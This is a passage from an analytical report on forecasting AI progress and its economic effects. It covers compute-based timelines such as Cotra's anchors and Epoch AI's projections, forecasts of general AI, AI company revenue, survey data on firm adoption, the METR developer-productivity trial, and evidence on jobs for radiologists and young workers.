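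Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her forecast. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time and lengthened it, reasoning that researchers can't directly optimise a transformative task that no model has yet performed. She said other people might have shortened it instead.

A simplified calculation shows how much this one input changes the date. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and the middle of Cotra's anchors is about 2.3 × 10³⁴. If growth doesn't flatten, effective compute reaches that level by the end of 2039 at 3.6x a year and by the end of 2030 at 10.7x. The second date agrees with the one Crox got by putting the corrected growth rates into the later model. But the 10.7x includes algorithmic progress of 3x a year, and that rate is still uncertain. With Hernandez and Brown's 1.7x instead, the date is 2034, and with the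 6x from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* it is 2028.

The forecast of ability has been tested only at its lowest anchor. Training Grok 4, which was released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had improved 3x a year since GPT-3, that was equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, slightly more than the lowest anchor. Grok 4 did not transform the world, so that anchor was probably too low.

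In her 2022 *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, these numbers imply a 23% chance that it will arrive in the next four years. If it hasn't arrived by 2040, they imply only a 20% chance over the following ten. One reader thought this drop too steep even if growth in compute levels off, because nobody can be confident about when that will happen.

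### How far an error moves the date

When compute grows quickly, a bad estimate of the requirement does little damage. The table shows how many years different errors add or remove.

| Growth in compute | 10x error | 1,000x error | From Cotra's lowest anchor to her highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 20 years | 80 years |
| 5x a year | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | 17 years |
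| 10.7x a year | 1 year | 2.9 years | 12 years |

If compute grows only as fast as Moore's law, the forecast date for human-level AI depends heavily on how much compute it is assumed to need. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* used three estimates of the speed needed to emulate a brain, 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second, and assumed that computing prices fall tenfold every four years. A machine would then compete with a human paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 or 2055. If compute grew 5x a year instead, the earliest and latest dates would be only ten years apart.

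But growth of 5x a year can't continue indefinitely, so forecasters have to guess when it will end. In 2022 Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run, without counting algorithmic progress. It assumed that the six-month doubling time of the deep learning era would gradually lengthen towards the roughly 20 months seen before it. It gave 75% weight to the slowdown coming after about eight years, 20% to twelve years and 5% to eighteen. The projection passed Cotra's median anchor in August 2046, with a 95% interval from 2039 to 2060.

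The next table uses Epoch AI's starting point, 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP in 2025, but switches abruptly from one doubling time to the other.

| Year in which fast growth ends | Compute passes Cotra's median anchor |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 2072 |
| 2030 | 2060 |
| 2034 | 2051 |
| 2040 or later | 2039 |

The dates differ by 33 years although every row uses the same requirement. Epoch AI assumes that growth slows gradually, so its own date is earlier than most of these.

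Epoch AI's upper bound for 2025 was 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Grok 4 used more than three times that. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the median anchor in 2036, even without better algorithms. If growth instead slowed to 2.5x a year in May 2027, when training runs may stop getting longer, it would take until 2043.

### Whether compute is the limit

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level AI. He thought the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive from a hardware trend alone.

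Moravec answered that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank and more groups shared them. AI progressed slowly in those decades. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines, and chess programs kept improving until they beat the world champion. After 1990 ordinary researchers' computers doubled in power every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech.

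This is decent evidence that a shortage of compute can hold a field back, but it doesn't show that compute is enough. Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas for progress in chess. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange published with the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter for progress. If it was the typical researcher's, a laboratory could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else.

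GPT-3 is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain does about 10²³ operations in 30 years. Training GPT-3 took three times as many, but GPT-3 was far from human-level, so matching a brain's raw computation wasn't enough for human-level AI with the methods of 2020.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model because he expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, none has so far. Effective compute is still a workable measure of progress, and the break in the trend around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was too small to change that. Yudkowsky also argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. His conclusion that Cotra's date was too late has held up better than her forecast.

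The blogger Nostalgebraist had a different complaint, that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. One growth rate did turn out to matter more than the details of her anchors, but it was the rate at which algorithms improved.

The best argument for forecasting from compute is that the alternatives did worse. Moravec wrote that in 1998 many experienced AI researchers thought fully intelligent machines were centuries away. In 2022, specialists and superforecasters gave low probabilities to results that language models achieved within three years. Forecasts from compute were also wrong, but Crox could find the faulty input and replace it, which nobody can do with an expert's intuition.

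### Forecasts from the same data

Forecasters in 2026 all had access to the same data on compute, efficiency and time horizons, but their dates for general AI still differed by decades.

The best-known early date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems follow within the year. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule, but that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, superhuman programmers would arrive in March 2028, 35 months after publication instead of 23.

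In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved their own forecasts to earlier dates. They estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The table shows Kokotajlo's median alongside those of the forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels. The Metaculus medians come from its question list of July 2026, and the panels' medians come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

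| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system": harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
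| Experts | Most of the expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions. Kokotajlo's event concerns one profession. The institute counts a system as AGI (artificial general intelligence) only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judging, therapy and programming. The two Metaculus questions had similar numbers of forecasters, about 1,800 and 1,900, so the four years between their dates are probably almost entirely due to the harder tests.

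The institute's dates also look earlier than they are because they assume that AGI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a conditional median of 2050 implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Definitions alone can't explain a gap of two decades. Someone who expects AI to automate programming in 2028 can expect AGI in the 2040s only if they assume that automated programmers won't speed up the remaining research much.

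A revision of Cotra's model gives an idea of how much this assumption affects the forecast. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI improving itself, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. If better AI raises the growth rate, each doubling can take less time than the last, until something else becomes scarce.

Tadepalli works out what it would take for the feedback to sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. AI must keep taking over a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will limit progress. It must also keep getting more efficient, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. He expresses each requirement as a return to research, where a return above 1 means that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the quantity being measured. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns exceed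 1.

His estimate of the return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations. In his model the smaller return determines the long-run pace. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 5%. At 2.52 it nearly triples the rate, provided the return for capability is at least as high, and at 0.45 it cuts the rate by about a third. Both an explosive and a fading feedback loop therefore fit the data on past progress.

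The model covers only the chips that run AI systems doing research, not those needed for experiments and for training new models. A shortage of those other chips could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

### Ability and deployment

Deployment explains little of the spread in the table of current forecasts, because the events being forecast are mostly about what AI can do. It matters much more for Cotra's target, because a company could train a model capable of transforming the economy years before the transformation happens, and her proxy estimates only the date of training.

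Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs from AI that clearly outthinks the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. Its author expects human-range AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. On this view, a forecaster who waits for economic change as the sign of human-level AI will probably see superhuman AI first.

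Governments could also delay the technology itself. Cotra's report did not try to model outside events that halt AI research. A reader of her 2022 update pointed out that if regulation held AI back by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no interference would look bad afterwards, even if its compute figures were good.

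## Revenue, adoption and productivity

AI systems change the economy only when people pay for them, fit them into their work and get more done as a result. Forecasts of these steps have missed in both directions since 2025. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew much faster than they had targeted, while the share of American firms using AI rose by only a few percentage points. In the best-known productivity trial, programmers and outside experts expected AI to speed up the work, but it slowed it down.

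### Revenue targets for 2026

AI companies usually publish a run rate, also called annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year. A company with sales of $5 billion in one month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it has never sold that much in a year.

In October 2025, Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) reported Anthropic's revenue targets, citing two unnamed sources. Anthropic expected an annualized run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and was aiming for $20 billion by the end of 2026 in its base case, or $26 billion in its best case. Lee's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) gives goals for revenue over the whole of 2026, which were $15 billion for Anthropic and, according to a leaked document, $30 billion for OpenAI. Lee thought there was an 80% chance that both companies would meet their goals.

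Anthropic passed its goal for the year by the end of June. Its first-half revenue was about $16.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), which describes the company's filing for a stock market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was another $17 billion, according to an updated filing covered in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

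| Goal | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's run rate, end of 2026 (unnamed sources) | $20–26 billion | $81 billion on 31 October (filing) |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | $15 billion | $33 billion in nine months (filing) |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 (leaked document) | $30 billion | Probably about $34 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate, fourth quarter (unnamed sources) | Just over $60 billion | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |

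The $81 billion figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

The $34 billion for OpenAI is a rough sum of four quarters. Revenue in the first was probably at least $5 billion, since Free Malaysia Today (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the run rate passed $20 billion in 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which relies on one unnamed person, implies about $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third. At a run rate of $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue would be $12.5 billion.

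OpenAI then missed a newer and higher target. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times based on unnamed sources, reports that the company's run rate barely moved in October and November and ended nearly 20% below its outlook. The sources mostly blamed the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. A single product launch can therefore determine whether a quarterly forecast is accurate.

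Even a company's current run rate can be hard to establish. In late September, news reports put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion, and OpenAI's finance chief later gave a similar figure on the record. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships. If a partner sells $100 of AI services and keeps $20, the gross method counts $100 and the net method counts $80. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so comparisons of their revenue are unreliable.

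### Growth of 80x a year

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at a conference covered by VentureBeat why the company was short of computing power. "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year," he said, but the company had seen 80x. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, is misleading because the 80x is an annualised rate for first-quarter revenue and usage. Revenue and usage roughly tripled in those three months (the fourth root of 80 is about 3), while under the plan they would have grown 1.8x. After one quarter they were therefore about 1.7 times as large as planned.

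The company's filings allow a comparison over a longer period. Two of the quarterly figures below come from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and the other three come from Nolan. The last column gives the growth since the row above as a yearly factor.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 10x |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 11x |
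| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 36x |
| Q3 2026 | $17 billion | 4.6x |

Revenue grew 12x from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, close to the 10x Amodei had planned for. Quarterly growth rates varied by a factor of eight, however.

A forecaster who started from the run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and assumed growth of 10x a year would have predicted $61 billion by the end of October 2026, about a quarter below the actual $81 billion. Assuming 80x a year would have given almost $350 billion, more than four times the actual figure. Reuters reported targets of $20 billion to $26 billion by December, but the October figure was already three to four times as high. The company may have given investors a cautious target while buying enough computing power for much higher revenue.

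None of the fast rates can last. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so extending Anthropic's run rate from October 2026 gives these dates:

| Growth per year | Run rate reaches 1% of world output | Run rate equals world output |
|---|---|---|
| 80x (early 2026) | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 10x (the plan) | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| 4.6x (third quarter) | August 2028 | August 2031 |
| 2.4x (July to October) | Late 2029 | Early 2035 |

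Revenue isn't quite comparable with output, because it includes what a company pays its suppliers, but no company's sales will equal today's world output by 2029. Like Moore's projection of chip sales, the calculation shows that growth must slow, but not when.

Growth has already slowed. Morningstar gives a run rate of more than $65 billion for July, so growth over the following three months was at most 25%, or 2.4x a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought in late October that growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. Price cuts explain part of the slowdown. Anthropic's filing estimates that they reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so revenue growth understates how fast use is growing.

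The companies' long-range goals imply much slower growth than this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If its 2026 revenue is about $54 billion, it would need to grow 1.9x a year to reach that target. OpenAI's forecast of more than $280 billion for 2030 implies growth of about 1.7x a year.

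### The share of firms using AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". Some respondents answered no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting, according to bureau interviews quoted in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by Ramp, which sells corporate cards. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions".

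Under the survey question's old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. That implies a rise from 5.7% to 9.6%. The new wording nearly doubled the figure within weeks. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg shows a break in the series at that point, since a continuous line would make the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

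The actual figure for July 2026 was 22%, between two simple extrapolations from the old series and closer to the linear one. Adding 3.9 percentage points a year to the 18% of November 2025 gives 20.6%, and growth of 68% a year gives 25%.

Firms' own forecasts were more accurate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that around the end of 2025, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The share using it was about 20% in early May 2026 and 22% in July, so the firms' forecast was right or slightly early. Allen reports a similar result for the first half of 2025. About 9% of firms had planned to use AI, and about 9% were using it by the end of June.

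Some reports nevertheless described adoption as flat. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated in late 2025 that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. That estimate used the old question, and the employment-weighted share under the new one was 32% at almost the same time. The evidence of a plateau in parts of the economy is better for early 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) finds no significant change in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, or in the information and finance sectors. Larger firms accounted for the overall increase.

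Other surveys give much higher levels of adoption because they count different things. Allen compares the Census Bureau's 18% with a survey of individuals, in which 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, and a survey of executives, which implies that 78% of workers are at firms that use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, adoption would be 0.9% when counted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment.

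None of these measures shows how much people use AI. In November 2025 only 12% of the workforce used generative AI at work every day. In the survey of executives, the most common answer for time spent using AI was up to an hour a week. This helps explain how revenue could grow much faster than adoption. The share of firms using AI was growing by about 35% a year, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue grew five- to sixfold in the year to September 2026. Some of that growth came from consumers and other countries. Much of the rest must have come from existing customers spending more, probably on software engineering in particular.

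### A trial that surprised its participants

Software engineering is also where researchers have measured productivity most carefully. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for.

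| Source of estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers, before the trial | 24% less |
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. After they finished, the programmers still thought AI had helped them, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves may be unreliable. They rejected most of the code the tools wrote, so they spent time reading and testing code they didn't use.

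The trial covered a few expert programmers using early-2025 models on large projects they knew extremely well. METR started a second trial later that year. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

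METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some declined to take part. Others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, leaving those where it made the least difference. The change between the two trials probably reflects real improvement, but the two estimates have wide intervals and different biases, so we can't use them to extrapolate a yearly rate.

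### More code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. They found no corresponding increase in downloads.

A team with two stages of work could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose programmers write 10 changes to a program each week and reviewers can check up to 13, so the team releases 10. AI then makes the programmers 2.8 times as productive, and they write 28. The reviewers can check only 13 of these, so releases rise by 30% and 15 unchecked changes pile up every week. If AI made the programmers ten times as productive, the team would still release 13 changes a week, and the backlog would grow faster.

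The team can release more by reorganising. If one programmer becomes a reviewer, the other three write 21 changes a week and the five reviewers check 16. That puts releases 60% above their original level, with the same staff and the same AI. But the manager has to notice the problem and retrain someone. If customers want only 13 changes a week, reorganising won't raise sales.

This makes it hard to turn a capability trend into a productivity forecast. The 180% measures one stage, and the 30% depends on how much spare capacity the next stage already had. If AI also learns to review code reliably, releases could jump even if it writes code no faster. A forecaster would need to know the capacity of every stage, which companies rarely measure.

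### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years ended in 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. Most doctors who began training in 2025 will qualify around 2030, so hospitals were not planning for the job to disappear soon.

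Hinton was more accurate about the technology. American regulators had approved more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025, and some match specialists on narrow tasks. But a study of three Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as advising other doctors and supervising trainees. If software read every image instantly and nobody checked its readings, a radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases. Even then, employment would fall only if demand for scans grew by less than about 60%.

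Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may yet be right about the direction, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of rising pay.

### Young workers

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment is about people at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use payroll records covering millions of American workers. In their August 2026 update, titled in part "No Widespread Displacement", employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no similar effect across the whole workforce.

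A gap of this kind can reflect growth in other workers' employment as well as job losses, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. In the first version of the study, from 2025, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had grown by 6 to 9%, which accounted for much of the gap.

Critics point to other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped recruiting, mostly at junior level. The gap also began to open when few firms were using the new tools seriously. The Stanford economists answer that the gap remains when they compare workers within the same firm and when they leave out technology companies. The comparison within firms rules out problems that affected a whole firm equally, but a firm short of money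 might still cut junior programmers before junior nurses.

Studies elsewhere have found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects of more than 1% from AI chatbots on earnings or hours. This doesn't directly contradict the Stanford result, since Denmark has different labour laws and an average over all ages can hide a decline among new graduates in a few jobs. How much of the decline in the Stanford data AI caused is still unsettled, so a forecaster who extrapolates the 19% gap may also be extrapolating the effects of other causes.

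### Slow or fast diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish inventing new methods and developing useful products from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products. Diffusion depends on how fast organisations can change. Their main historical example is the electric motor, which did little for factories for about 40 years, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. They also argue that early adoption figures exaggerate the impact. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

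Amodei accepts that diffusion takes time but thinks AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology. The revenue figures are his best evidence, because a company that pays several times as much for AI as it did last year presumably gets some value from it. Allen's data on individuals also support his view. Generative AI use at work grew by 31% in the year to November 2025, and it grew faster in the last quarter than in any earlier quarter of the series.

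The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI can reorganise work as well as do it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a capable AI agent might read a company's documents, learn its procedures and take over the reviewing as well as the writing. The queue in the two-stage example would then disappear without a new manager. The evidence so far suggests slow diffusion in most of the economy and fast diffusion in programming, where mistakes are easy to detect and the users built many of the tools themselves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap between coding activity and releases should persist for years, so their case would be much weaker if it closed quickly.

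### Economic quantities with a usable trend

Firm adoption is the most promising economic series for a short forecast. The Census question is now stable, the sample is large, and firms' own plans have been accurate six months ahead. Long forecasts are much less reliable. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by 6 points a year, its pace since November 2025, it will go from 22% in July to 50% in early 2031. If it instead grows by 35% a year, it will reach 50% in early 2029.

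Yearly revenue also follows a trend, but forecasts based on it have very wide errors. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to Anthropic's quarterly figures, gives a median forecast of about $200 billion for the third quarter of 2027 alone, with a 95% interval from $50 billion to $780 billion. The company's own 2028 target averages about $49 billion a quarter, just below the bottom of that interval, so either the target is very cautious or the company expects the trend to break. The formula also doesn't account for the size of customers' budgets. Industry-wide revenue would be a better series than one company's, because it doesn't change when customers switch supplier, but the companies would first have to count sales the same way.

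Total output is easier to forecast because AI has hardly affected it so far. Over the decade before Lee wrote, inflation-adjusted US output grew 1.4% to 3.4% a year, apart from the rebound after the pandemic. Lee therefore gave a 90% chance that output would grow no more than 3.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though he expected AI companies to keep growing fast. Such a forecast is likely to be right in an ordinary year, but it would give no warning if AI began to speed up the economy.
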